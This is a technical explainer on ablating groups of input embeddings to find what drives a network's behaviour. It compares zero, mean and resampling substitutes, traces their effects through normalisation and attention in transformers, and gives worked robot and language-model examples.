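# Ablating groups of input embeddings to find what drives a network's behaviour

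## What does it mean to ablate a group of input embeddings?

A neural network computes with numbers, so words, pictures and sensor readings must first be converted into numbers. An input embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that represents one piece of the input before further processing. Ablating a group of input embeddings means overwriting some of those vectors in a trained network, running the network as usual, and measuring how its behaviour changes. Researchers do this to find out which part of an input a behaviour depends on. For example, they may want to know whether a language model based its answer on a passage in the prompt, or whether a robot arm relies on its camera or its joint sensors to steer.

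A language model's software splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a learned vector, the embedding, for each one in a table. A group is a set of embeddings that the experimenter replaces together, and it could be the embeddings of all the tokens in one passage. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a small group, the tokens of a hint such as "Hint: B" inside a prompt. They delete these tokens, which shifts any later text to earlier positions, whereas overwriting the embeddings would leave everything else in place.

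Many vision networks split an image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector with a learned layer. All the patches of one image form a natural group, so if a robot has two cameras, an experimenter can ablate one image and keep the other. The robot's joint readings are usually a much smaller group, perhaps a single vector computed from a list of angles. Position embeddings encode where a token is in the sequence, and many networks add them to the token vectors. Overwriting them before that addition keeps the words but removes the explicit record of their order. Some newer designs handle position inside later layers, so they have no position embeddings to overwrite.

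The word "ablation" comes from biology, and Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, brought it into that field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. In an influential early study of neural networks, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded an image classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball in the same picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the idea to embeddings instead of raw pixels. They set single coordinates of word vectors to zero in trained language networks, and also erased whole words. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fitted 26 methods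 into one framework, which defines each method by how it removes features, what model behaviour it examines and how it summarises the result.

### The effect and the procedure

The quantity of interest is a difference between two averages:

effect = E[m(x)] − E[m(x with group G set to r)]

Here x is an input, G is the group, and r is the substitute, the value that replaces the group's embeddings. The behaviour measure m turns the behaviour into a number, and E is the average over the chosen inputs. Suppose a robot picks up the right cup in 80% of test scenes, but in only 50% when the embeddings from its wrist camera are replaced. The effect is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Some papers subtract the other way round. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the clean value from the ablated one, so readers need to check signs before comparing results.

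An effect can also be negative. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found words whose erasure improved a sentiment classifier, such as "revelatory" in a film review that was negative overall but praised one performance. If a group helps on half the inputs and hurts on the other half, the average may be near zero, so it is worth keeping the individual differences as well as the mean.

To ablate a hint, for example, the experimenter first chooses the behaviour to study, such as the model answering B to a multiple-choice question. The experimenter then decides which embeddings belong to the group. If the group includes only the hint's letter, the prompt still contains a labelled hint with nothing in it after ablation. The last choice is what to substitute for the group. Zero substitution uses the zero vector, mean substitution uses the group's average over a reference set of inputs, and resampling uses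 the group's actual value from another, randomly drawn input. With any of these, the output must no longer depend on the old content. Covert and colleagues make this a formal requirement. Blurring part of an image fails it, because a blurred mountain is still recognisable.

The next choice is how to measure the effect, and different measures can give rather different results. The share of questions answered with B changes only when an answer flips, while the log-probability of B also reflects smaller shifts. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in their strongest sentiment network, while no word scored above 8.3 in their weakest. They interpreted the gap as greater sensitivity to sentiment words. But part of it may come from dividing by the original log-likelihood, which inflates the score when the network was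 already nearly certain of the label.

The experimenter runs the network twice on each input, once with the original embeddings and once with the group overwritten. Both runs use the same weights, and the same seed for any random sampling. In the second run, every later layer computes from the altered embeddings. Because both runs use the same inputs, differences in difficulty between questions don't bias the comparison.

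### An intervention on one network

Overwriting the hint changes one thing and holds the question and the weights fixed. Comparing the model's answers across many prompts with different hints would establish little. The model probably does answer B more often when the hint points to B, but whoever wrote the hints may have attached them to questions where B was correct and the model would have answered B anyway. Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning behind overwriting to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, overwriting is a "do" operation, which sets a variable's value instead of observing it.

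The choice of replacement values can remove this advantage. One way to drop a feature is to average the output over values that are plausible given the features left in place. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this confuses observation with intervention, and that the replacement values should not depend on the remaining features. Suppose two cameras film the same scene and a network's output depends only on camera A. If we keep camera B's images and replace A's with images that fit B's view, the output will track B, even though the network does not use it. Covert and colleagues favour plausible values when the aim is to measure information, but concede that features can then look important even if the model does not use them.

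The result of an ablation applies only to the network that the experimenter ran. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shows several classifiers that fit a simulated data set of 300 points about equally well but depend on one variable to very different degrees. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) builds on the same observation by mapping variable importance across a whole set of good models. Finding that one robot controller depends on its wrist camera is therefore weak evidence that another controller with the same success rate does too.

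The result of an ablation also depends on the test inputs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) gives the example of two delivery orders that differ only in a signature field, where one requires a handover and the other lets the courier leave the parcel. If the test set has no such pair, removing the field could show no effect. The result also depends on the substitute value. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature's causal relevance, for outcomes in the world, as the largest divergence that any two of its settings can produce. Applied to a network's output, that standard is far stricter than a single ablation, which tries only one replacement for each input. The substitute can also cause an effect by itself if the altered input is off-distribution, that is, unlike the inputs the network was trained on.

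### Retraining, and ablation inside the network

In an older use of "ablation", engineers leave out an input, train a new network without it, and measure how well that network performs. This tests whether a network could learn to perform well without the input, whereas overwriting tests whether the existing network does so without retraining. The two meanings are easy to confuse, because Covert and colleagues' catalogue uses "feature ablation" for a method that trains separate models.

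The two tests can give very different results. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. Their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on clean pictures to 0.5%, but new classifiers that they trained from scratch on the degraded pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels were therefore still useful for classification, even though the original classifier failed without the rest. The same reasoning applies to embeddings, although this experiment removed raw pixels.

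Hooker and colleagues conclude that a test without retraining cannot separate lost information from artefacts of the replacement. This is fair for their purpose, which is to grade methods that rank pixels by importance, but one of their demonstrations has a different interpretation if the question is what a particular model depends on. They fitted a least-squares model to sixteen artificial features, only four of which carried any signal about the label. Removing the other twelve first quickly ruined the fitted model's accuracy, while refitted models lost no accuracy until the informative four began to be removed. They count this as a failure of the test without retraining. But their formula adds one shared noise term to all sixteen features, and a least-squares fit will generally give weight to the twelve to cancel that noise in the four. The fitted model therefore did depend on the twelve,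 and a refitted model would cancel the noise in another way.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky saw something similar in real word vectors, though they removed single coordinates rather than whole embeddings. Networks that used GloVe vectors, a standard set of pretrained word embeddings, relied heavily on coordinate 31 in almost every task. After the researchers removed it and retrained, coordinate 26 became dominant. Performance did not drop when they removed both and retrained again.

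Ablating internal components uses much the same formula for a different purpose. Kramár and colleagues overwrite neurons and attention heads, the units that move information between token positions, to find which components produce a behaviour. Overwriting a group of input embeddings tests what information the behaviour depends on, wherever the network processes it. It matters that the overwriting happens at the input, because after a few layers other positions may hold copies of what a passage contained, and overwriting only the passage's own positions at that depth could leave much of that information intact. The same caution applies to systems that first pass an image through a separate encoder, because each patch vector it outputs may already contain information from neighbouring patches.

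Strong internal activity is also a poor guide to what drives the output. In one photograph Zeiler and Fergus tested, the most active feature in a late layer responded to lettering on a car, but covering the wheel impaired the classification most.

Input groups are also easier to search than neurons, because an experimenter with five groups can test them all. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, and they need approximations to search that many.

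### Necessity and sufficiency

A group is necessary for a behaviour if overwriting the group makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if the behaviour survives overwriting everything else. Neither property implies the other. A question and the passage that answers it may both be necessary, though neither is sufficient alone. When two passages state the same answer, either may be sufficient, and neither may be necessary.

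Definitions differ on how much a behaviour must change before it counts as failing. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) treats a feature as necessary if removing it changes the model's decision. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which averaging the features out over a reference distribution must bring the prediction within a tolerance ε of the baseline, which is the prediction when every feature is averaged out. Suppose a network gives an answer a probability of 0.9, its baseline is 0.2, and removing a passage lowers the probability to 0.45. If another answer now leads, the passage is necessary by the first definition, but it is necessary by the second only if ε is very loose, at 0.25 or more. It is better to fix the threshold before seeing the results.

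*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, treats necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. Its "comprehensiveness" score, which is close to necessity, is the probability of the predicted class on the full text minus its probability after the selected tokens are removed. Its "sufficiency" score is the full-text probability minus the probability with only the selected tokens left, so a low score means that the tokens suffice. Both scores are computed without retraining the model.

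One of their tasks asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They ranked the tokens with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs, and averaged the results over cuts from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens. Removing the top-ranked tokens lowered the probability by 0.437, against 0.081 for tokens in random order. Keeping only the top-ranked tokens still lowered it by 0.389, against 0.487 for random ones. The selected words were clearly necessary but, on average, far from sufficient. The second pair of figures is less reliable than the first, because the texts in this task average 16 tokens and keeping only the smallest percentages leaves almost nothing that resembles a sentence.

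## What does the network receive when a group is set to zero or to its mean?

Setting a group of embeddings to zero or to its mean keeps the group's positions in the sequence. Every layer still computes something at those positions, and other positions can still use the result. What they receive depends on the substitute and on details of the network's design. This is easiest to see by following each substitute through the first layers of a transformer, the design behind most language models and many vision networks.

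A transformer keeps one vector for each position and updates it in steps. In a common arrangement, each step is

new x = x + F(Norm(x))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. F is either attention, which moves information between positions, or a small network that processes each position separately. F takes the normalised copy as input, and its output is added to the original x.

### A zero vector before the first attention layer

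In a network that adds position embeddings to its word embeddings, zeroing only the word embedding leaves the position embedding in place. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) writes a token's starting vector as mv + p, where v is the direction of the word embedding, m is its length and p is the position embedding. If mv is set to zero, normalisation enlarges p to the standard size, so the first layer receives a full-sized vector that contains only position, which ordinary text does not produce. To get an actual zero, the experimenter has to overwrite the sum. The newer designs without position embeddings avoid the problem because they typically rotate vectors inside the attention step instead, and rotation leaves a zero vector unchanged.

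The next step is normalisation, and the two common kinds treat zero differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for layer normalisation, and Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the one for root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of x² + ε)

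Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's own coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If x is zero, RMSNorm outputs zero, while LayerNorm outputs its bias β, which is generally not zero and is the same at every zeroed position.

The result depends on the model. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), recent language models such as LLaMA-4 and Qwen3 typically use RMSNorm. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) examines LayerNorm in the Vision Transformer and in wav2vec 2.0, a speech model. A robot controller that joins a vision encoder to a language model may therefore contain both. Setting a group to zero could then produce a fixed non-zero signal in the vision encoder but a true zero in the language model.

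Shrinking an embedding has little effect until it is almost zero, because normalisation mostly undoes the shrinking. For an embedding of length 1 with 4,096 coordinates and ε = 10⁻⁶, halving the embedding changes the size of RMSNorm's output by less than 1%, and cutting it to a tenth still leaves about 84% of the usual size. The output approaches zero only when the typical coordinate is far below √ε, or 0.001. Gradually fading out a passage would therefore produce almost no change at first, then an abrupt one near zero.

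### Zeroed tokens still take attention

Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. To update a position, it compares that position's query with every key to get scores, takes the exponential of each score, and divides each result by their total to get weights that sum to 1. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

A zeroed token has a key of zero, so its score is 0. But exp(0) is 1, and the token still gets a share, as Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, points out. Suppose one informative key scores 2 and three other tokens have been zeroed. The informative key's weight is

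e² / (e² + 3) = 7.39 / 10.39 ≈ 0.71

The other 0.29 of the weight goes to the three zeroed tokens, whose values are zero, so the gathering position receives only 71% of the informative value. Masking the three tokens, which leaves them out of the sum, would have raised the informative token's weight to 1.

A score of 0 can also be higher than a token's original score. If the three original tokens had each scored −1, they would have received 13% of the attention between them. Zeroing them more than doubles that share, to 29%. With a hundred zeroed tokens instead of three, the informative key would receive only 7% of the weight. Attention heads that focus sharply on one token are much less affected. A key that scores 8 would still receive 97% of the weight against the same hundred tokens.

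These figures assume RMSNorm and no bias terms in the key and value calculations. With LayerNorm, each zeroed token's key and value are computed from LayerNorm's bias, β, so its value would no longer be zero and its attention score could be any number. Before positional information is applied, all zeroed tokens would have the same score.

Gong's paper shows how much of the network would have to change for a zero vector to mean "nothing here". It multiplies each token's attention weight by ‖h‖² / (τ + ‖h‖²), where h is the token's vector and τ is a small constant. This factor is 0 for a zero vector and close to 1 for vectors that are long relative to √τ. In a test with two blocks, changing the attention alone did not keep a zero vector at zero, because the ordinary components around the attention could make it nonzero.

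### Later layers can refill the position

A zeroed position also gathers information through attention. Its query is zero, so every attention score is 0 and all the weights are equal. As Gong notes, the position then receives the plain average of the values at all visible positions. In a language model, these are the position itself and all earlier positions.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a recovery, in which one attention layer brings a near-zero vector at any position after the first back to normal scale. They studied embeddings that shrank almost to zero during training, not ones an experimenter overwrote, but the arithmetic is the same.

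This means a zeroed passage soon fills with information from the text before it. Suppose the passage has a hundred tokens and follows twenty real ones. In the first attention layer, every zeroed position takes an equal-weighted average of the twenty real values and however many zeros come before it. Without bias terms, the resulting vectors differ in length but point in the same direction, and the next normalisation largely evens out the lengths. By the second layer, the passage has become about a hundred near-copies of a summary of the preceding text. The ablation still removes the passage's own content, but later positions that attend to the passage now receive many copies of this summary, which they never received in that form in the original network.

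The first position is an exception because nothing comes before it. Many language models start each input with a beginning-of-sequence token, which gives every later position something to average. It's best to keep that token out of the group.

Some newer language models, such as the Mamba family, replace most or all attention layers with gated layers. A gated layer keeps a running summary of earlier tokens and multiplies what it retrieves from that summary by a gate computed from the current token. In Mamba, the gate is zero when the token is zero, so nothing from the summary reaches that position, and it stays near zero through successive layers. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which mixes Mamba and attention layers, Liu and colleagues found that one near-zero token still had a length of about 2 × 10⁻³² after the first layer. When they forced that layer's gate open, the length rose to 0.61.

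They are concerned with training, where such tokens can inflate gradients by more than 30 orders of magnitude. Ordinary inference is unaffected, but zero substitution still produces a refilled position in a model like Llama and a nearly empty one in a model like Mamba, so the same ablation is not quite the same intervention in both.

### The length and direction of a mean

Averaging makes vectors shorter. Take n embeddings of length 1 and let c be the average cosine between pairs of them. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The squared length of their mean is

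1/n + (1 − 1/n) c

When n is large, the squared length of the mean is close to c, so if c is 0.1, the mean has length √0.1, or about 0.32. Averaging cancels what distinguishes the tokens from one another and leaves the direction they share.

RMSNorm then restores the lost length. Apart from the effect of the small constant ε, its output does not depend on the length of its input, so it brings the mean to the same size as any real token. To do this, it scales the mean by about 3.2 times as much as it scales a real token. With the dimensions and ε of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, ε would reduce this factor to about 2.8.

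A typical real token in this example also has a component of 0.32 along the shared direction, together with a much larger component of its own. After normalisation, the mean lies entirely along the shared direction and is about three times as large as a real token's component in that direction. So although the mean is closer in direction to most tokens than they are to each other, it isn't a typical input to the first layer.

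If we ignore position and bias terms, the key computed from the mean is also 3.2 times the average of the real tokens' keys, so its attention score is 3.2 times their average score. If the real tokens score 0.5 on average against some query, the mean scores about 1.6. When three copies of the mean sit beside the informative key from the earlier example, that key's weight is 0.34, compared with 0.71 beside three zeros. The remaining 0.66 goes to the mean's value, whereas the zeroed tokens contributed nothing. If the average score is negative, the mean takes less attention than a zero would. Heads within the same layer could differ in whether the mean or a zero takes more attention.

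The network also carries forward the original vector alongside the normalised copy, and the original stays short. If the first layer adds an update of the usual size to a vector a third of the usual length, the update will make up most of the vector at that position from then on.

If the experimenter writes the same mean at every position in a passage, the passage also looks like a single repeated token. Real text contains runs of repeated tokens, such as rows of dashes or spaces, but never runs of a token with this embedding.

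### Choices in constructing a mean

Zero substitution needs no data, but "the mean" is not a complete instruction. The experimenter has to decide what to average.

A pooled mean averages over all the group's tokens in all the reference inputs and gives one vector for the whole group. A per-position mean averages separately at each position in the group. The two differ most when inputs have a fixed layout. If every prompt in the reference set has "Hint:" at the same place, the per-position mean there equals the embedding of that word, so the ablation keeps the label and changes only the letter after it, while a pooled mean destroys the label too. In free text, the fortieth token has no special role, so per-position means over enough inputs all come out close to the pooled one. Images from a fixed camera are more like the prompts with a fixed layout, since the patches at the bottom of the frame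 may always show the same table.

The choice of reference set matters at least as much. If every hint in the set reads "B", the per-position mean of the letter is the embedding of "B". Replacing a "B" with this mean changes nothing, so the measured effect is zero however strongly the model follows hints. If the set has equal numbers of A, B, C and D, the mean lies between their four embeddings. A mean keeps whatever the reference inputs have in common, so the ablation tests only whether the network depends on what varies among them. For example, if a robot's reference images all come from one kitchen, their mean retains much of that kitchen's appearance, and the experiment can't establish whether the controller depends on it.

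The number of reference inputs affects the result too. With c = 0.1, the mean of a thousand embeddings has length 0.32, but the mean of ten has length 0.44, because it still contains a tenth of each embedding. If the test input is one of the ten, some of its content survives the ablation, so it is safer to draw the reference set from other inputs.

In a network that adds position embeddings to word embeddings, the experimenter can average the word embeddings before position is added, or average the sums. Both give the same result for a per-position mean, because every reference input has the same position embedding at a given place. With a pooled mean, averaging the sums also averages the position embeddings across places. Every token in the group then gets the same averaged position embedding, so an experiment meant to remove a passage's words also removes their order.

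For images, the layer that turns a patch into an embedding is usually linear, so the average of many patch embeddings equals the embedding of the average patch. Replacing the embeddings with their mean at this layer is therefore equivalent to feeding in an averaged picture. The outputs of a full image encoder, however, depend nonlinearly on the pixels, so their mean need not correspond to any picture.

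### Mean embeddings compared with blank tokens

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly compare replacing the raw input with replacing its embeddings, using models that accept text, images, audio and video in one prompt. They keep the model's original answer fixed, hide part of the input, and measure how far the average log-probability of the answer's tokens falls, in nats (natural-logarithm units). They normally replace the raw input with a placeholder of the same length (black frames for video, silence for audio, blank tokens for text). As a check, they also tried overwriting the embeddings with a mean.

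For text, the two fills gave very different results. Hiding one random passage lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.70 nats per token with mean embeddings and by 0.03 with blank tokens. An answer token typically fell to 18% of its original probability with the mean fill, but only to 97% with blanks. Each question came with fifteen passages quoted from a document, and only about a fifth were relevant, so we would expect hiding a random one to cause only a small loss. Even when Yan and colleagues blanked the passage that their method ranked as most important, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lost only 0.31 nats. The loss from the mean fill was also about the same whichever passage they hid. They conclude that it measures the damage done by the replacement and not the role of the passage, and the results are hard to interpret any other way.

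They did not investigate why the mean did so much damage. Repetition alone can't explain it, because a passage of blank tokens is just as repetitive. The remaining explanations are the vector itself or long runs of that particular vector, and both fit the calculations above. It is also unclear which mean they used. They say they replaced a unit's embeddings "by their mean", which most naturally refers to the passage's own average. That average would still carry some trace of the passage's topic, so it would fail the requirement that the output no longer depend on the old content.

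The two fills gave nearly the same results on video and audio. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the most important 20% of a clip gave 0.016 nats with black frames and 0.014 with the mean on video, and 0.069 with silence and 0.078 with the mean on audio. The differences were similarly small for MiniCPM-o 4.5, a model from another family.

Unlike the 1.70, these figures are the loss from hiding the most important seconds minus the loss from hiding the same number of random seconds. If the mean fill did a fixed amount of damage wherever it was applied, the subtraction would cancel it. So the agreement shows that the choice of fill barely affected how much more the important seconds mattered than random ones, but not that mean embeddings were harmless in video or audio.

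They may well have been less harmful there, though. One second of video produces hundreds of embeddings, and if these resemble one another closely, their mean will resemble them too. If their average cosine similarity were 0.8 instead of 0.1, for example, the mean would have a length of 0.89, and normalisation would hardly enlarge it.

### Where the zero goes in

"Zero" can mean several things. Gong distinguishes a zero vector from a measurement that happens to be zero and from a learned mask token, which is an ordinary embedding that may carry information. For a robot's joints, a reading of zero degrees is a real pose. If the software first rescales the readings so that their average is zero, setting them to zero gives the average pose, just as setting them to their mean does. After the embedding layer, the two substitutions generally differ, because that layer usually adds a bias, so the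 average pose no longer maps to the zero vector.

*Malformer* (Howard, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), a malware detector for Windows programs, shows how much the location can matter. It converts each program file into four forms: disassembled code as text, a list of function calls taken from a graph, and a colour image and an audio clip, both made from the raw bytes. A separate encoder turns each form into a vector, and a final network classifies the file from the four joined vectors.

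When Howard and colleagues fed an image of all zeros into the image encoder, the detector's predictions became heavily skewed. They suggest this is because of padding. The image has room for three mebibytes of data, and the software fills any unused space with zeros, so an all-zero image may resemble an extremely small program. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why an image of all ones also skewed the predictions, since padding never produces such an image. The paper gives no figures for either skew.

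For their main ablation, they instead let the image encoder run and replaced its output with zeros. Accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.9%. They attribute the small drop to the zeros' resemblance to dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. On this account, the final network had already learned to work with zeros in its input. The resemblance is only partial, because dropout normally removes scattered values and this ablation removed the whole image vector at once. The vector serves as an input embedding for the final network, although it is an internal activation of the full detector.

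### When zero is familiar and when it is arbitrary

A zero resembles the network's training inputs if training regularly put zeros in the same place. Padding and dropout do this, as does a data pipeline that fills in zeros when a sensor fails. Otherwise the zero vector is a point in embedding space like any other, and training doesn't guarantee how the network will respond to it.

There is direct evidence that zero is usually an unfamiliar word embedding for language models. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 openly available models and found 67 with usable tokens whose embeddings have almost zero length. All 67 store their input embeddings separately from the table used to predict output tokens. In such models, a standard training setting called weight decay shrinks every input embedding slightly at each step, and only tokens that occur in the training text receive updates that counteract this.

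The researchers checked this explanation on OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training data is public. None of the model's 251 near-zero tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from that data. Every token that did appear had an embedding with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. In a model like this, a word whose embedding is set to zero is much closer to a token that never occurred in training than to the absence of a word.

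The benefit of having trained with the replacement input is harder to measure. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that had always received an empty image alongside the text with classifiers that had trained on real images and received the empty one only at test time. Those trained with the empty image did better in all 27 combinations of network and data set. Their F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy out of 100) was 81.85 against 66.35 in one case, but 68.99 against 68.96 in another. Familiarity with the empty image doesn't account for all of the difference, because a network that trains without images also has to learn to get more out of the text.

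A substitute that the network saw in training can still carry information about the label. In *Malformer*, Howard and colleagues ablated the text and the call graph by feeding in an empty string, as they had in training whenever the software failed to extract one of these from a file. In their larger data set, which they split for training and testing, the text was missing for 24% of the malicious files and 5% of the harmless ones, while the call graph was missing for 14% of the malicious files and 30% of the harmless ones. An empty text field is therefore mild evidence of malware, an empty graph is mild evidence of a harmless file, and the detector could have learned both associations.

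## Why can zero and mean substitution give opposite answers?

Zero and mean substitution can disagree, even in a network that handles both well, because they remove different parts of a group's value. That value is the sum of a part that is constant across inputs and a part that varies. Zero substitution removes both parts, while mean substitution removes only the varying part.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write the split in a form equivalent to

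g(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here g(x) is the group's value on input x, μ is its mean over the reference set, and δ(x) is its deviation from that mean. Their g is an attention head's output, an internal activation, but the same algebra applies to an input embedding. If a camera's embedding barely changes from scene to scene, μ is large and δ(x) is small, so zero substitution makes a much bigger change than mean substitution.

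In the simplest case, the behaviour measure is a weighted sum of the group's coordinates, with fixed weights w, plus a contribution from the rest of the input. On a single input, zero substitution lowers the measure by w·μ + w·δ(x), and mean substitution lowers it by w·δ(x). If the experimenter tests on the same inputs used as the reference set, the deviations δ(x) cancel in both averages, so the average effect is w·μ for zero substitution and zero for mean substitution.

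Suppose w·μ is 2, and w·δ(x) is −1 on half of the inputs and +1 on the other half. Zero substitution lowers the measure by 1 on the first half and by 3 on the second, for an average drop of 2. Mean substitution raises it by 1 on the first half and lowers it by 1 on the second, for an average change of 0. The averages differ, but the gap between the two halves is 2 with both substitutes. An experimenter who records the change for each input would therefore find that it depends on δ(x) in the same way under both.

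Real networks are not this simple. Many measures, such as the rate of a behaviour, depend on whether some total crosses a threshold, which can make zero and mean substitution disagree more.

### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a robot closes its gripper when A + B − 5 is above 0. A summarises the camera image and is either 4 or 6. B summarises the instruction and is either −2 or +2. All four combinations are equally likely. The mean of A is 5 and the mean of B is 0, so zero and mean substitution are identical for B.

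The table shows A + B − 5 and whether the gripper closes. Agreement is the share of inputs on which the robot does what it did before the ablation.

| A | B | Original | A set to 0 | A set to its mean, 5 | B set to 0, also its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | −3, open | −7, open | −2, open | −1, open |
| 4 | +2 | +1, closed | −3, open | +2, closed | −1, open |
| 6 | −2 | −1, open | −7, open | −2, open | +1, closed |
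| 6 | +2 | +3, closed | −3, open | +2, closed | +1, closed |
| Rate of closing | | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement | | | 50% | 100% | 50% |

In the original network, B alone determines what the gripper does, and it closes whenever B is +2. But zeroing A cuts the rate of closing from 50% to 0%, while zeroing B leaves it at 50%. An experimenter who looked only at the rate would conclude that the robot relies on its camera and ignores its instructions, when the opposite is true.

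Zeroing B does change the robot's behaviour. The gripper starts to follow A, so it still closes on half of the inputs, but not the same half. Agreement with the original behaviour falls to 50%, which is chance level.

Measuring agreement doesn't fix the problem with zero substitution, because zeroing A gives 50% agreement, the same as zeroing B. But the errors differ. With A at zero, both errors are cases where the gripper stays open when it should have closed. With B at zero, there is one error in each direction. Errors in only one direction suggest that the ablation has shifted a total past a threshold, while errors in both directions suggest that the network no longer distinguishes between its inputs.

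Setting A to its mean changes nothing, while setting B to its mean lowers agreement to 50%. Mean substitution therefore correctly picks out B, but only if the experimenter measures agreement, because neither group's substitution affects the rate. Of the four combinations of substitute (zero or mean) and measure (rate or agreement), this is the only one that picks out B.

### When the constant part matters

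The robot does use A. A supplies a steady 5 that cancels the −5 in the rule, so if the camera signal dropped to 0, the gripper would never close. But A doesn't explain why the gripper closes on some inputs and not on others. Zero substitution tests whether the network needs the group's usual value at all, while mean substitution tests whether the differences among the group's usual values matter.

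Sometimes the first question is the important one. Suppose every prompt to a chatbot begins with "Answer in French", and we want to find what makes it answer in French. Substituting a per-position mean over these prompts puts the instruction back and shows no effect, as with the hints that all read "B", while zero substitution removes the instruction. If the reference prompts asked for many different languages, the choice of language would be part of δ(x) instead of μ, and mean substitution would remove it too.

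The experimenter can also test the constant part by subtracting the mean and keeping the deviation. In the robot example, A then becomes −1 or +1, the total never rises above −2, and the gripper never closes. Doing the same to B changes nothing, because B's mean is already 0. Together with the mean substitution results, this shows that A matters only for its constant part and B only for its variation. After the mean is subtracted, the output can still depend on the old content, so this isn't an ablation in the sense used so far. The shifted values may also be as unlike those the network was trained on as a zero would be.

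A good argument against relying on zero substitution to compare groups is that two networks that compute the same function can give opposite results under it, just because one stores a constant in the group and the other stores it elsewhere. For example, we can rewrite the robot's rule by subtracting 5 from A in advance and dropping the −5. A is then −1 or +1, and the gripper closes when A + B is above 0. The robot behaves as before on every input, but zeroing the new A is the same as setting the old A to its mean, so an effect of 50 percentage points disappears.

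Mean substitution gives the same result for both versions. In a real network, training decides how to divide such constants between the embeddings and the biases of later layers, and there may be nothing meaningful about the division. (If normalisation comes between the two, the network can't move a constant from one to the other so freely.)

### A case in which both fail

Mean substitution can mislead as much as zero substitution. Suppose a group a is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the network's output is a². The output is then 1 on every input. The mean of a is 0, so both zero and mean substitution set a to 0, and the output falls to 0. Both show a large effect, even though the variation in a never changes the output. Measuring agreement with the original output doesn't help, because it falls to 0%. Resampling a would correctly show no effect, since the squares of −1 and +1 are both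 1.

Mean substitution fails because later steps can turn a varying input into a constant. In this example μ is 0 and δ is −1 or +1, but δ² is always 1. Replacing the group with its mean removes δ, and so also removes the constant that the network computes from it. A nonlinear function's value at the average input generally differs from the average of its values. Mean substitution therefore removes only the variation from the group itself, but it can also remove constants that the network computes from the group.

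Embeddings have a property of exactly this kind, which is their length. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared coordinates, and over the reference set

average of ‖g(x)‖² = ‖μ‖² + average of ‖δ(x)‖²

In the earlier example, the embeddings have length 1 and their mean has a squared length of 0.1, so the deviations from the mean account for the other 0.9. Length carries no information about which token is present, but mean substitution still removes most of that length, and normalisation only partly compensates.

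### Experiments in which the two disagreed

The following direct comparisons of zero and mean substitution all concern internal activations. The arithmetic is the same for input embeddings, but the effects may differ in size.

In 2026, someone working in their spare time posted a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, to a web forum. They trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activity into thousands of features, and picked out a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Each of their 2,000 test sequences contained a pair of tokens, a short gap, and then the first token of the pair again. Zeroing the output of one attention head cut the feature's activity by 57%, while replacing that output with its mean raised the activity by 7%.

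This evidence comes from one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run. Even there, zero and mean substitution did not always disagree, since a second feature fell by about 30% under both when the experimenter ablated a different head.

The experimenter preferred the result from the mean, arguing that no head ever outputs exactly zero in training, so the network may react unpredictably to one that does. That may be part of the explanation, but another possibility is that the mean preserved the signal being tested. It was computed from the same test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If the head outputs a steady signal whenever something has repeated, that signal is present in every sequence and therefore in the mean. The head could then strongly drive the feature and still show no effect under mean substitution, like the instruction to answer in French.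 Using a mean over sequences without repetitions would help separate the two explanations.

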